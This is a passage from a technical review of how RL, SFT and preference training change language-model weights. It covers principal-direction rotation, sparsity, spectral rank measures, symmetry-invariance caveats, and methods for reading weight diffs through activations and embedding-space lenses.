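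Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that small rotations don't require training on the model's own answers. They found the same pattern in two Llama models trained with DPO and SimPO, which learn from a fixed set of judged answers. So the first part of the theory, which derives the small steps from learning on the model's own answers, doesn't directly explain these two models.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied the source of the answers and the learning rate independently. They trained Llama-3.2-1B to match the word probabilities of larger Llama models, using answers from either the small model or the larger one. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, 85% to 90% of the weights stayed within 10⁻⁶ of their starting values, compared with 52% to 60% at a rate five times higher. At a given rate, training on the model's own answers never made the update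 sparser. This comparison used distillation rather than RL and concerns sparsity, not angles, but it suggests that the learning rate can produce much of a difference that researchers often attribute to the source of the answers.

Some differences between RL and SFT remain at equal learning rates. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) gave both methods the same learning rate and amount of data, then undid a random share of each model's weight changes. The SFT model kept nearly all of its performance, while the RL model clearly got worse. So the RL weight changes were less redundant, but this result does not show where they lie relative to the principal directions.

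Si, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, found that full SFT of LLaMA3-8B increased the largest singular values and left the top singular vectors nearly perpendicular to the originals. This could mean that SFT changed the principal directions, or only that some of them swapped places, because the paper compared vectors by position, the first with the first and so on. Principal angles between the top-k subspaces are unaffected by a swap when both directions are among the top k.

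By contrast, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reports that SFT and RL rotated the matrices almost identically in models that learned an arithmetic card game, with principal angles rising from 25–30° to 90°. These angles probably reflect a problem with the measurement. The paper describes using all the singular vectors, and the example matrix in Llama-3.2-11B, one of its two models, has 4,096 of them in a 14,336-dimensional space. Two unrelated random subspaces of this size would also have principal angles between about 25° and 90°, and ordinary fine-tuning is very unlikely to make a matrix unrelated to its starting point.

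### Principal weights and small weights

Zhu and colleagues also looked at the positions of the changed weights. Following *LIFT the Veil for the Truth*, they rebuilt W₀ from its k strongest directions and called the largest entries of the result the principal weights. These are positions in the matrix, so they only approximate the principal directions. Zhu and colleagues used them as a proxy for the weights the model's behavior is especially sensitive to, because measuring that sensitivity directly would take too much computation.

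They then computed the share of changed weights that were principal weights. If principal weights make up 30% of the matrix, this share would be 30% by chance. After RL, it was below chance in many layers.

Small weights, by contrast, changed more often than chance, as rounding alone would predict. Rounding may also partly explain why principal weights, which tend to be large, changed less often than chance. Shen and colleagues found that small weights, defined as the smallest 30%, made up 31.9% of the changed weights after SFT, 53.6% after on-policy distillation and 73.5% after RL. Combining these figures with the share of all weights that changed gives the approximate chance that a small or larger weight changed.

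| Training | Smallest 30% of weights that changed | Other weights that changed |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 98% | 90% |
| On-policy distillation | 83% | 31% |
| RL | 68% | 11% |

Small weights changed more often under all three methods. After SFT, nearly every weight had changed, so small weights could have made up at most 32.4% of the changed weights. Their actual share was 31.9%, which is therefore no evidence that SFT updates affect small and large weights alike. If an update grew from the size of the RL diff to the size of the SFT diff, the share of small weights among its changed weights could pass through a similar series of values.

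Zhu and colleagues tried to account for weight size by excluding small principal weights, and the overlap with the changed weights fell further below chance. But this leaves only the larger principal weights, which rounding also makes harder to change, so both explanations predict the fall. A better control would compare principal weights with other weights of the same size. This should be feasible, because *GeoRA* (2026) found that being small and lying away from the principal directions are nearly independent in Qwen3-8B. Two masks, each selecting 20% of the weights by one of these criteria, shared 4.55% of all weights, compared with 4% expected by chance.

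Wu and colleagues showed that the pretrained model need not determine how weights change, even if it determines which ones change. Two RL models they studied had almost perpendicular updates.

### Rotating a layer without changing the model

Zhu and colleagues' most direct test of the second part of the theory altered the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing its outputs. An attention layer has several heads, each with its own part of the value matrix and the output matrix. The value matrix produces a vector for the head, and the output matrix reads it. One can rotate that vector with an orthogonal matrix R, provided that the output matrix undoes the rotation:

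1. Multiply each head's part of the value matrix by R.
2. Multiply the matching part of the output matrix so that R meets its own inverse, Rᵀ.
3. Since RRᵀ is the identity, the layer computes exactly what it did before.

They applied such rotations in layer 25. In layer 20, they also shuffled the order of the heads, which leaves the outputs unchanged as well. They then trained the altered model with RL and compared the changed positions with those from a run on the original model. The overlap fell to chance in the altered layers but stayed as high in the other layers as between two ordinary runs. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the pretrained geometry causes the pattern.

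The experiment rules out a fixed preference for particular rows and columns. But it can't separate the effect of principal directions from the effect of weight size, because both alterations move the small weights as well as the principal ones. Shuffling the heads moves every small weight to a new position, and rotating a head mixes its entries, so different positions hold small values afterwards. If RL simply changed the smallest weights, the overlap with the original run should also collapse.

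The alterations also preserve the geometry that matters for the theory. Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix leaves the singular values unchanged and rotates the singular vectors on one side together. With the same data and plain gradient descent, training would give a rotated version of the same update, with the same rank, energy and principal angles. Adam and bf16 rounding act on individual entries, so the actual update could differ from this rotated version, but finding that different entries changed doesn't show that it did.

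Undoing the alteration would make the test more informative. For the shuffled heads, one could put the changed positions back in their original order and see whether the overlap returns. For the rotated heads, one could predict the new positions once from the new small weights and once from the new principal weights, and see which prediction works better.

### Forcing RL into the main directions

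If RL must avoid the principal directions to work well, forcing its updates into them should worsen the results. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training only selected weights of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and freezing the rest. The table gives average scores on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Weights that could change | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
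| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| All except principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Small | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Small or not principal | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Training the principal weights gave the worst scores, about a point and a half below training the other half. The model's answer probabilities also moved away from the original model's more slowly than in the other runs. The principal weights may be unsuitable for RL, or rounding may have erased more of their updates because they are larger. Repeating the run with float32 weights or a higher learning rate would test the second explanation. Training the small weights gave better scores than training the non-principal ones at both points, so this experiment doesn't favour direction over size as the explanation. The differences are also modest, and the table doesn't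 report variation between repeated runs.

Zhu and colleagues also tested PiSSA, the LoRA variant that starts from the strongest singular vectors of W₀. Thinking Machines had suggested that PiSSA might improve on LoRA in RL, but Zhu and colleagues predicted that it would not. They tried three ranks and three learning rates on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, and also ran a test on Llama-3.2-3B. PiSSA had no clear advantage over LoRA, and its training often collapsed at higher learning rates. Zhu and colleagues attribute the collapse to forcing RL into the principal directions.

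A later paper with Hanqing Zhu among its authors gives a different explanation. PiSSA differs from LoRA in its scale as well as its directions. It starts with

B = Uᵣ√Σᵣ and A = √ΣᵣVᵣᵀ,

where Uᵣ and Vᵣ hold the r strongest output and input directions of W₀, and Σᵣ holds their singular values. Large starting values in A and B make the first change to the weights larger. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*, prove that, to leading order, it is at least σᵣ times as large as it would be without the scaling, where σᵣ is the smallest singular value in Σᵣ.

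They then separated the effect of scaling from the effect of the chosen directions. MiLoRA uses the same scaling as PiSSA but starts from the weakest directions of W₀. Two new methods omit the scaling and start B at zero, as ordinary LoRA does. LoRA-RLPO starts A from the strongest input directions, and LoRA-RLMO starts it from the weakest. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks after 500 steps of RL at rank 16.

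| Method | Starting directions | Scaled by singular values | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Random | No | 62.4% |
| LoRA-RLPO | Strongest | No | 65.0% |
| LoRA-RLMO | Weakest | No | 63.8% |
| PiSSA | Strongest | Yes | 4.6% |
| MiLoRA | Weakest | Yes | 51.7% |

LoRA-RLPO had the best average score, and its A matrix stayed close to the strongest input directions throughout training. Its lead over ordinary LoRA is smaller than the 3.0-point standard deviation of LoRA's own score, but training in the principal directions clearly doesn't have to cause the collapse seen with PiSSA. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that learning there is "not inherently harmful" but more fragile. When they removed only the scaling from PiSSA's initialization, the collapse came later and was weaker. The same change made MiLoRA nearly as stable as LoRA. Lowering the learning rate during training also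 rescued MiLoRA but not PiSSA.

So a weaker version of Zhu and colleagues' claim still stands, namely that RL tolerates less movement along the principal directions. LoRA-RLPO doesn't test the full claim, because it fixes only the starting input directions. The matrix B starts at zero and can learn any output directions, including ones that are weak in W₀.

### The apparently opposite result

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging*, argue that the part of an RL update that improves reasoning is concentrated in the base model's "spectral space". Their method, Subspace-Aligned Rewiring (SAR), edits a finished model as follows:

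1. Compute ΔW and keep only its strongest directions, for example the top 1%.
2. Express the result in the singular directions of W₀, which gives the matrix M = U₀ᵀΔWV₀.
3. Convert M back into a weight change, U₀MV₀ᵀ, and add it to W₀.

This process removes anything outside the span of U₀ and V₀. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 31.7% before RL, 40.3% after it, and 40.2% with the SAR version at 1% of the directions. A 32-billion-parameter model kept 4.4 of its 5.1 points of improvement at 1%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with RL directly from a base model needed 30% of the directions to come close to its full score.

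Whether this result contradicts Zhu and colleagues depends on which singular directions U₀ and V₀ contain. The paper defines the spectral space using all of them but describes the algorithm as using only the top k. If all of them are used, the projection leaves any update to a square matrix unchanged, because the matrix's singular vectors span the whole space. It can remove part of an update only when the matrix isn't square, as in the MLP, because the singular vectors then span only part of the space on the longer side. Using all the directions would therefore make the result compatible with an update that avoids the principal directions entirely.

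The reported sizes make it doubtful that the claim refers to only the top 1% of directions. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, M would then need only about 30,000 numbers in total, roughly 15 by 15 for most matrices, but the paper gives 9 million. The claim would be striking if it did refer to only the top 1%, because a random diff has about 0.01% of its energy within the top 1% of both the input and output directions, and a diff that avoided them would have even less.

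The controls also suggest that the first step, keeping only the strongest 1% of ΔW, accounts for most of SAR's performance. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this step without the projection gave 75.5% on AIME 2025, compared with 75.2% for SAR and 75.8% for the full RL model. This agrees with Cai and colleagues' finding that a few directions of an RL diff can preserve its benefit. The projection seemed to help when the model had many attempts at each problem, as SAR solved 28 of the 30 problems within 32 attempts and the version without projection solved 26. It also seemed to help greatly when merging a mathematics model with a coding model, raising the mathematics score from 36.3% to 43.4%. However, both mathematics scores reported for the merge without projection are identical to those of a different merging method elsewhere in the paper, and its coding score is identical to SAR's, so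 there may be a copying error.

The two papers could both be right even if SAR uses only the top directions. The SAR model's matrix is U₀(Σ + M)V₀ᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values of W₀. As in Quercia and colleagues' analysis, diagonal entries of M rescale existing directions, while off-diagonal entries link different directions and so rotate the singular vectors. If M links only the top k directions to each other, and they remain stronger than the rest, the subspace they span doesn't change. The principal angles that Zhu and colleagues measured would then be zero, even though the singular vectors had rotated within that subspace.

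Tests on the 1.5-billion-parameter model suggest that these connections matter. The model scored 38.5% on AIME 2024 with only the off-diagonal entries of M, but 30.7%, slightly below its starting score, with only the diagonal. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found that restoring a fine-tuned model's original singular vectors changed its performance much more than restoring its original singular values, after both SFT and RL. The principal directions may therefore act differently after RL, even though Zhu and colleagues report that the singular values stay nearly constant.

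Zhang, Yu and colleagues also report cases where the projection performs worse than the full model. For a model trained with RL for more than 4,000 steps, SAR reached about 43% on AIME 2024, against 52% for the full model. They suggest that long training does more than rearrange what the base model already has. Long training also tends to produce a larger weight change, which may simply be harder to compress.

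### What predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the change in a model's outputs is a better predictor of forgetting than whether the update spares the principal directions. They measured the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' answers on the new task. The larger the divergence, the more the model had forgotten on other tasks, whether it was trained with RL or SFT.

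To compare many possible predictors of forgetting, they trained a small three-layer network to recognise digits and items of clothing. They then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even image and any odd digit for an odd one, and measured forgetting on the clothing. SFT used one arbitrary set of correct labels, while RL rewarded every correct answer. For each predictor, the table shows how much of the variation in forgetting a fitted curve explained.

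| Measure | Variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model on the new task | 96% |
| Largest singular value of the weight change | 58% |
| Squared weight change, weighted by importance for the old task | 58% |
| Total absolute weight change | 34% |

The second row, ‖ΔW‖₂, is the quantity in the rotation bound. It had some predictive value, but much less than the change in the model's answers. Sparsity and rank had none, because in float32 they were the same for every method. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation. The comparison with weight-based measures was made only in the small network and didn't include principal angles.

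Shenfeld and colleagues then tested whether RL itself was responsible for the lower forgetting by changing the SFT labels. When they chose the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL. Their explanation is that RL strengthens correct answers the model already gives, so it usually finds a solution close to the original model, while ordinary SFT can pull the model towards distant solutions.

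Piskorz and colleagues found no such advantage to using a model's own answers in distillation. Average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks moved by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one, and the source of the answers made only a modest difference. The results may be compatible, because both versions of distillation trained the model to match the same larger model, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' RL and SFT runs could end at very different solutions. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the best trade-offs across many training settings, so one badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the gap they found between RL and SFT.

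## Do equal statistics mean equal changes in computation?

In the small network that Shenfeld and colleagues studied, the weight changes had the same rank and sparsity under every training method, although some methods caused far more forgetting than others. Altaf found a similar mismatch in language models by varying what the models could learn from the training data.

### Instructions, Wikipedia, code and scrambled text

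Altaf fully fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on four kinds of text: instructions with answers, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and the same Wikipedia articles with the words shuffled within each article. Shuffling leaves little to learn beyond how common each word is. All runs of a model used the same optimiser settings and about the same number of tokens. The table gives the stable rank of the updates as a fraction of full rank.

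| Training data | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Python code | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Scrambled Wikipedia | 0.042 | 0.009 |

On Qwen, the stable rank of the update is nearly the same whether the model is fine-tuned on instructions, Wikipedia or code. On SmolLM2 the differences are too large to be noise, since repeating a run with a new seed and new data changed the stable rank by at most 0.0003. But the value for the instruction update falls between the other two, so stable rank doesn't reveal which update taught the model to follow instructions.

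On Qwen, the amount of training mattered more than the choice among these three datasets. Python files are long, so the code run took only 680 steps, compared with 1,840 for instructions. When Altaf trained on code for about as many steps as on instructions, the stable rank rose from 0.094 to 0.114.

Scrambled text gave the most concentrated update in both models, with 9% of the energy in the top direction on Qwen and 21% on SmolLM2. Treating a low stable rank as the sign of a small, targeted skill would therefore single out the run that had the least to learn. Altaf suspected that this update mainly pushes the model towards frequent words, but the top directions of the instruction and code updates do this too, and the cause is still unknown.

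Preference training gave an even closer match. Altaf ran DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers, starting from the Qwen instruction model, then repeated the run with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of the pairs. The second run used the same text and amount of training but had no consistent preference to learn. On about 190 new pairs, the first model favoured the better answer 65% of the time and the second 51%, about chance. The two updates were equal in size and had stable ranks of 0.053 and 0.055.

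The difference between two models can look like a fine-tuning update even when neither was fine-tuned from the other, as Altaf showed by accidentally comparing two unrelated OLMo 2 checkpoints.

### What did separate the runs

The directions of the updates carried more information than their spectra. Altaf first took the 16 strongest output directions of each update and measured the overlap between pairs of updates, where 1 means the same subspace. On Qwen, two runs on the same kind of data overlapped by 0.26 to 0.32, and runs on different kinds (instructions, Wikipedia and code) by 0.20 to 0.22, compared with about 0.04 for random directions. However, this measure could not separate the real DPO runs from the half-swapped one. The real run overlapped by 0.28 with a second real run and by 0.27 with the half-swapped run.

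The overlap ignores sign, so an update and its exact negative would score 1. Reversing a preference label reverses the push that the label gives the weights, which is just what the overlap misses. The signed cosine, which is the cosine similarity between two whole updates, keeps this information:

cos(ΔW₁, ΔW₂) = Σᵢⱼ (ΔW₁)ᵢⱼ(ΔW₂)ᵢⱼ / (‖ΔW₁‖ ‖ΔW₂‖).

| Pair of updates on Qwen2.5-0.5B | Signed cosine | Training examples in common |
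|---|---|---|
| Instructions, two seeds | 0.189 | 19% |
| Wikipedia, two seeds | 0.080 | 1% |
| Instructions and Wikipedia | 0.006 | – |
| Instructions and code | 0.003 | – |
| Real DPO, two seeds | 0.084 | 16% |
| First real DPO and half-swapped DPO | 0.040 | 100% |
| Second real DPO and half-swapped DPO | 0.001 | 16% |

The second real DPO run gives the fairest comparison, because it shares 16% of its pairs with each of the others. Its update had a cosine of 0.084 with the first real run's update and 0.001 with the half-swapped run's. Some of the similarity to the first run could come from the shared pairs, whose effects would have cancelled out in the swapped run because half of them had reversed labels there. Altaf made only one swapped run, so the cosines show that the updates differ but not how much of the difference is learned preference.

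A low cosine doesn't prove that two models learned different things. The two instruction runs had a cosine of only 0.189, though they trained on the same kind of data and had nearly equal stable ranks.

### The same singular values in random directions

Altaf's most decisive test started from a real update, the difference between Qwen3-0.6B and its base model. For each attention and MLP matrix, Altaf built a new update with the same singular values but random singular vectors, and added it to the base model. The two updates therefore have the same energy, stable rank, effective rank and every other measure computed from singular values. A further control used random numbers scaled to the same size. The table shows accuracy on the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set.

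| Model | Accuracy | Change in effective rank of W |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.5% | – |
| Base plus random numbers (two draws) | 4.1%, 4.8% | 0.50% |
| Base plus real singular values in random directions | 5.8% | 0.48% |
| Instruct model (base plus real update) | 64.5% | 0.13% |

With the real directions, the update gives a working assistant. With random ones, the same singular values ruin the model.

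The last row used a different prompt from the others. The base models received eight worked examples and could write up to 256 tokens, while the instruct model received each problem in its chat format and could write up to 512. When Altaf added the real update to the base model and kept the base model's prompt, accuracy was only 19.9%, largely because 59% of the answers hit the token limit. Among finished answers, 42% were right, compared with 7–8% for the randomly changed models and 63% for the base model. Real and random directions therefore still differ under the same prompt, but by less than in the table. The test covers one small model and one task.

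Ranking the updates by perplexity on Wikipedia text would have reversed their order. Perplexity rose from 18.1 to 33.1 with either kind of random update and to 50.1 with the real one. The real update raised it more because an instruct model no longer predicts plain web text well. Judging what an update did therefore also requires a suitable test of behavior.

### Is post-training superficial?

The effective rank column bears on a dispute about post-training, the SFT and RL that turn a base model into an assistant. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and post-training mostly teaches it which style and format to use. To test this, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timber*, compared the effective rank of W in the base and instruct versions of Llama and Qwen3 models with up to 30 billion parameters. They found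 almost no difference. For example, one matrix of Qwen3-14B had an effective rank of 935 in both versions. They infer that post-training largely preserves the singular subspaces of the weights, and with them the knowledge from pretraining.

Effective rank is computed from singular values alone, so it can't show whether the singular subspaces have changed. Post-training could rotate every singular vector of W and leave the effective rank exactly the same. Altaf also showed that almost any update of the size post-training makes would leave effective rank nearly unchanged. In seven pairs of base and instruct models, the real updates were 1% to 13% as large as the weights. Neither these updates nor random ones of equal size changed the effective rank of W by more than 0.5%, even though the random update to Qwen3-0.6B destroyed the model's ability to do mathematics. The real updates changed effective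 rank 1.6 to 3.8 times less than the random ones, so they have some structure, but it is visible only by comparison with the random updates. An unchanged effective rank is therefore compatible with a superficial, deep or destructive change.

Effective rank depends only on a matrix's singular values, and a swap experiment suggests that these matter less than the singular vectors. In *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, He and Cao (2025) replaced the singular values of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct's weight matrices with those of the base model, multiplied by a constant, and kept the instruct model's singular vectors. Accuracy went from 85.1% to 85.6% on GSM8K and from 65.5% to 61.7% on the harder MATH-500. Most of what post-training added therefore survived without the new singular values.

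He and Cao also undid the change to the singular vectors on one side of each attention matrix, and accuracy fell to 0%. When they applied the same rotation to both sides, accuracy returned to 84.5%. They conclude that this coordinated rotation carries the core of what post-training teaches. But a small random update would also rotate the two sides together. Singular vectors with nearly equal singular values mix easily, and the input and output vectors then rotate by almost the same angle. These rotations cancel in the product, so the weight matrix hardly changes. Undoing only one of them leaves mismatched vectors and a very different matrix. The collapse to 0% therefore shows that the two sides must match. Testing the claim about what post-training teaches would have required a random update of equal size as the control, but He and Cao used a separately pretrained model.

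The hypothesis is about abilities, so it may be easier to test by measuring them. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how large a program, in bits, must be added to a model to reach a given score. Pretraining made high scores achievable, and post-training greatly reduced the size of the program needed to reach them. For post-trained models, programs larger than about 10,000 bits improved scores little further. These results support a version of the hypothesis, but the post-training data included the training sets of the mathematics and instruction-following benchmarks. This measure would distinguish Altaf's random update from post-training because it depends on the model's scores.

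### An edit based on effective rank

Wu, Yang and colleagues also used effective rank to edit instruct models. Post-trained models tend to give better single answers than their base models but less varied ones, so they can lose when each model gets many attempts at a problem. The Timber edit tries to restore some variety by moving the weights slightly back towards the base model:

1. Compute ΔW between the base and instruct models, and its SVD.
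2. Let K be the effective rank of ΔW, rounded up.
3. Keep the K strongest directions and multiply the singular values of the rest by λ, which is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8.
4. Add the result to the base weights.

They report that the edit raised the average score of each of the seven models they tested by 0.4 to 1.7 points. Qwen3-0.6B gained most on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, where its accuracy rose from 23.7% to 28.8%. They say they chose λ by performance on a separate mathematics competition. But for all seven models, the chosen value also gave the best average of the three values on the benchmarks they report, so the gains may include some luck.

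The effective rank of a full update is close to that of noise, so K is high and the edit changes very little of the update. On Qwen3-0.6B, it leaves 83% of the directions and 98.9% of the energy unchanged. Altaf compared it on that model with two larger edits, using eight answers per GSM8K problem. One halved all directions beyond the stable rank. The other shrank the whole update evenly, by an average factor of 0.75, to the same final size. The table shows the change in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

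| Edit | Average accuracy | At least one of eight answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Timber, λ = 0.2 | 0.0 (−0.8 to +0.8) | +0.2 (−1.4 to +1.8) |
| Timber, λ = 0.5 | +0.7 (0.0 to +1.6) | +0.8 (−0.6 to +2.3) |
| Directions beyond the stable rank halved | +0.6 (−0.5 to +1.7) | +1.8 (+0.2 to +3.5) |
| Whole update shrunk evenly | +3.4 (+2.4 to +4.5) | +2.7 (+1.1 to +4.2) |

Timber had no detectable effect, while shrinking the whole update evenly helped. On this benchmark, the gain seems to come from making the update smaller, and choosing directions by their place in the spectrum added nothing.

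In Altaf's re-test on GPQA-Diamond, Timber changed accuracy by less than a point at every λ, and each interval included zero. The re-test used only Qwen3-0.6B in its non-reasoning mode, although Wu, Yang and colleagues report gains in the reasoning mode too. Altaf also used different prompts and capped answers at 2,048 tokens instead of 8,192, though doubling the cap made no difference. The test's 198 questions are too few to rule out a gain of one to three points.

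In their own comparison on Qwen3-8B, removing the weakest 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the update's directions gave GPQA-Diamond scores of 45.0%, 47.5%, 44.1% and 46.6%, against 45.6% with no edit. The scores go up and down as more directions are removed, which looks more like sampling noise than an effect of the directions.

Even shrinking doesn't always help. In Altaf's results, it lowered GPQA-Diamond accuracy by 3.1 points, though the interval just includes zero. Wu, Yang and colleagues found that shrinking by a factor of 0.95 helped Llama-3.2-1B slightly, but smaller factors made it much worse.

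### Weighting each direction by its inputs

The algebra explains how a spectrum can stay the same while the computation changes. For an input x, the update changes a matrix's output by ΔWx. The squared length of this change equals tr(ΔW xxᵀ ΔWᵀ), where tr adds up the diagonal entries. Averaging over many inputs affects only xxᵀ, so

average of ‖ΔWx‖² = tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) = Σ σᵢ² × average of (vᵢᵀx)²,

where C is the average of xxᵀ. This is the sum that Wang and colleagues used to estimate forgetting, but it holds for any set of inputs. Each direction's energy counts only in proportion to how strongly the inputs activate it.

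Consider an update with two directions:

| | Strength σ | Mean squared input along v | Share of energy | Average squared effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction 1 | 10 | 0.0001 | 99% | 0.01 |
| Direction 2 | 1 | 1 | 1% | 1 |

The stable rank is 1.01, so a single direction appears to dominate the update. Keeping only that direction would lose 99% of the update's effect, even though it would preserve 99% of the energy. Energy measures the effect correctly only when inputs are equally active in every direction, that is, when C is a multiple of the identity matrix.

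*CARE* (2026), a method for compressing models, uses another form of the same identity. For a weight change ΔW, the average squared effect is the energy of ΔW√C, where √C is the matrix whose square is C. We can therefore apply any of the usual rank measures to the singular values of ΔW√C. In the example, these values are 1 and 0.1, and the larger one belongs to direction 2.

In *Essential Subspace Merging for Multi-Task Learning*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2026) truncated the updates from several fine-tuned models, then merged the models into one. Choosing which directions to keep by their effect on outputs instead of by singular value raised the average score from 66.3 to 74.3 on eight language tasks and from 80.6 to 82.3 on 20 image tasks.

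The formula can also compare two updates. If D = ΔW₁ − ΔW₂, then tr(DCDᵀ) is zero exactly when both updates change the output in the same way for every input in the sample. The updates can still differ along directions that no input activates, so they can have a low cosine and still have the same effect on the sampled inputs. Measuring this for Altaf's two instruction runs would show whether their effects are more similar than their weight changes, which have a cosine of 0.189.

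Two updates can have effects of the same size but change the outputs differently. An update ΔW and its negative, −ΔW, have the same sparsity, singular values and average squared effect on any inputs, but they push every output in opposite directions. The average squared effect, tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ), also depends on the text used to compute C, since an update may have a large effect on chat prompts and almost none on encyclopedia articles.

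### Sparsity depends on the coordinates

Sparsity has a further problem, because it depends on how the model happens to number and orient its internal vectors. Rotating an attention head, as Zhu and colleagues did in their test on Qwen3-4B-Base, shows this. A rotation R replaces the head's value matrix W_V with RW_V and its output matrix W_O with W_ORᵀ, and the head's output stays the same. Applying the same rotation to the base and fine-tuned models leaves both functions unchanged but turns ΔW_V into RΔW_V. For a head with two dimensions and a rotation of 45°, it could look like this:

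```
original diff       rotated diff

1  0                0.71  -0.71
0  1                0.71   0.71
```

In the small example, the rotation reduces the diff's sparsity from 50% to zero but leaves both singular values at 1, since a rotation preserves the whole spectrum. In Llama-2-7B, a head's part of the value matrix has 128 rows and 4,096 columns. A diff that changes one weight per column leaves 99.2% of these weights unchanged, but after a typical rotation it changes them all.

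Zhu and colleagues describe the positions of the weights that RL changes as "largely invariant to datasets and RL recipes". If that holds, knowing which weights changed reveals little about which task a model learned.

The freedom to rotate varies across the network. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that query heads sharing one value matrix must also share one rotation. The query and key matrices of most current models allow only rotations within separate pairs of coordinates, because these models encode word order by rotating those pairs. In the MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately, so a general rotation would change the result. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists renumbering the hidden units as the one transformation that always remains when they all use the same function. Renumbering moves the changed weights but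 keeps their number, so counting changed weights per hidden unit in the MLP is more meaningful than counting them per coordinate inside an attention head.

Rotations preserve the singular values, but other changes of coordinates generally don't. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that any invertible matrix can replace R, as long as the output matrix applies its inverse. A simple example is multiplying one head's value matrix by 10 and dividing its output matrix by 10. Suppose that fine-tuning changed the value matrices of two heads by one direction of strength 1 each, with perpendicular input directions. The value diff has singular values 1 and 1 and a stable rank of 2. After the first head is rescaled in both the original and fine-tuned models, the singular values are 10 and 1 and the stable rank is 1.01, though each model computes the same function as before.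 Only the exact rank stays the same under every invertible change, and it is almost uninformative for full fine-tuning.

Rescaling also affects tests with a fixed tolerance. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that in the MLPs of Llama-style models, multiplying a hidden unit's row in one matrix by a constant and dividing its column in the next matrix by the same constant leaves the model's function unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.00001, so a weight in that row that changes by 0.000005 counts as unchanged. If the unit is rescaled this way by a factor of 10 in both the original and the fine-tuned model, the difference becomes 0.00005 and the weight counts as changed.

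Training could in principle move a model along these symmetries and produce a large ΔW with no change in function. Jin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning tends to rotate singular vectors because matched rotations of neighbouring matrices have so little effect on the model's output. But a rotation that leaves every output the same can't explain anything the model learned. Plain gradient descent also doesn't favour such a rotation, because the loss is constant along a symmetry and the gradient has no component in that direction. Adam and weight decay can still cause some drift, because they don't follow the gradient exactly.

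The input-weighted formula would count this drift as a real effect because it includes only one matrix, and the next matrix undoes the change. For an attention head, comparing the products W_O W_V before and after fine-tuning avoids this error. Every rotation and rescaling inside the head cancels in the product, so the product's diff and the singular values of that diff depend only on what the head computes.

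## What is learned by reading the changed directions together with activations?

Weighting an update by its inputs shows how much it changes a layer's output, but not what that change does for the model. To find out, researchers follow individual directions, each of which adds σᵢ(vᵢᵀx)uᵢ to a matrix's output for an input x. Describing a changed direction as a mechanism means answering four questions:

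1. Which inputs excite it, in the sense of making vᵢᵀx large?
2. What does it write? In other words, what does uᵢ mean to the rest of the model?
3. Which later component uses what it writes?
4. What happens to the model's behavior when someone removes or adds it, compared with a matched control, such as an equally large change in an unrelated direction?

The singular values answer none of these, because the same values can belong to any set of directions.

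Most attempts to answer these questions rely on the residual stream, the running vector that a language model keeps for each token. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. The writers are the two matrices in each layer whose outputs are added to the stream, the attention output matrix and the last matrix of the MLP. The readers are the matrices that take the stream as input.

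### What a changed direction writes

A language model scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying the final residual stream by an embedding matrix. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, applied the same multiplication to weights inside GPT-2. This turns any vector that a layer adds to the stream into a ranked list of tokens, without running the model on any text. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 to judge the sentiment of film reviews, applied the multiplication to the weight changes, and got words that describe attitudes towards films.

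This projection treats a direction u from the middle of the network as if it reached the end unchanged, although later layers rotate and mix it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) corrects for this with the J-lens, which has one matrix J for each layer. J is the average response of the final residual stream to a small change at that layer, measured on ordinary text, so Ju estimates what u becomes in the final residual stream. The refined J++-lens averages separately over groups of similar activations and gives the noisy groups less weight.

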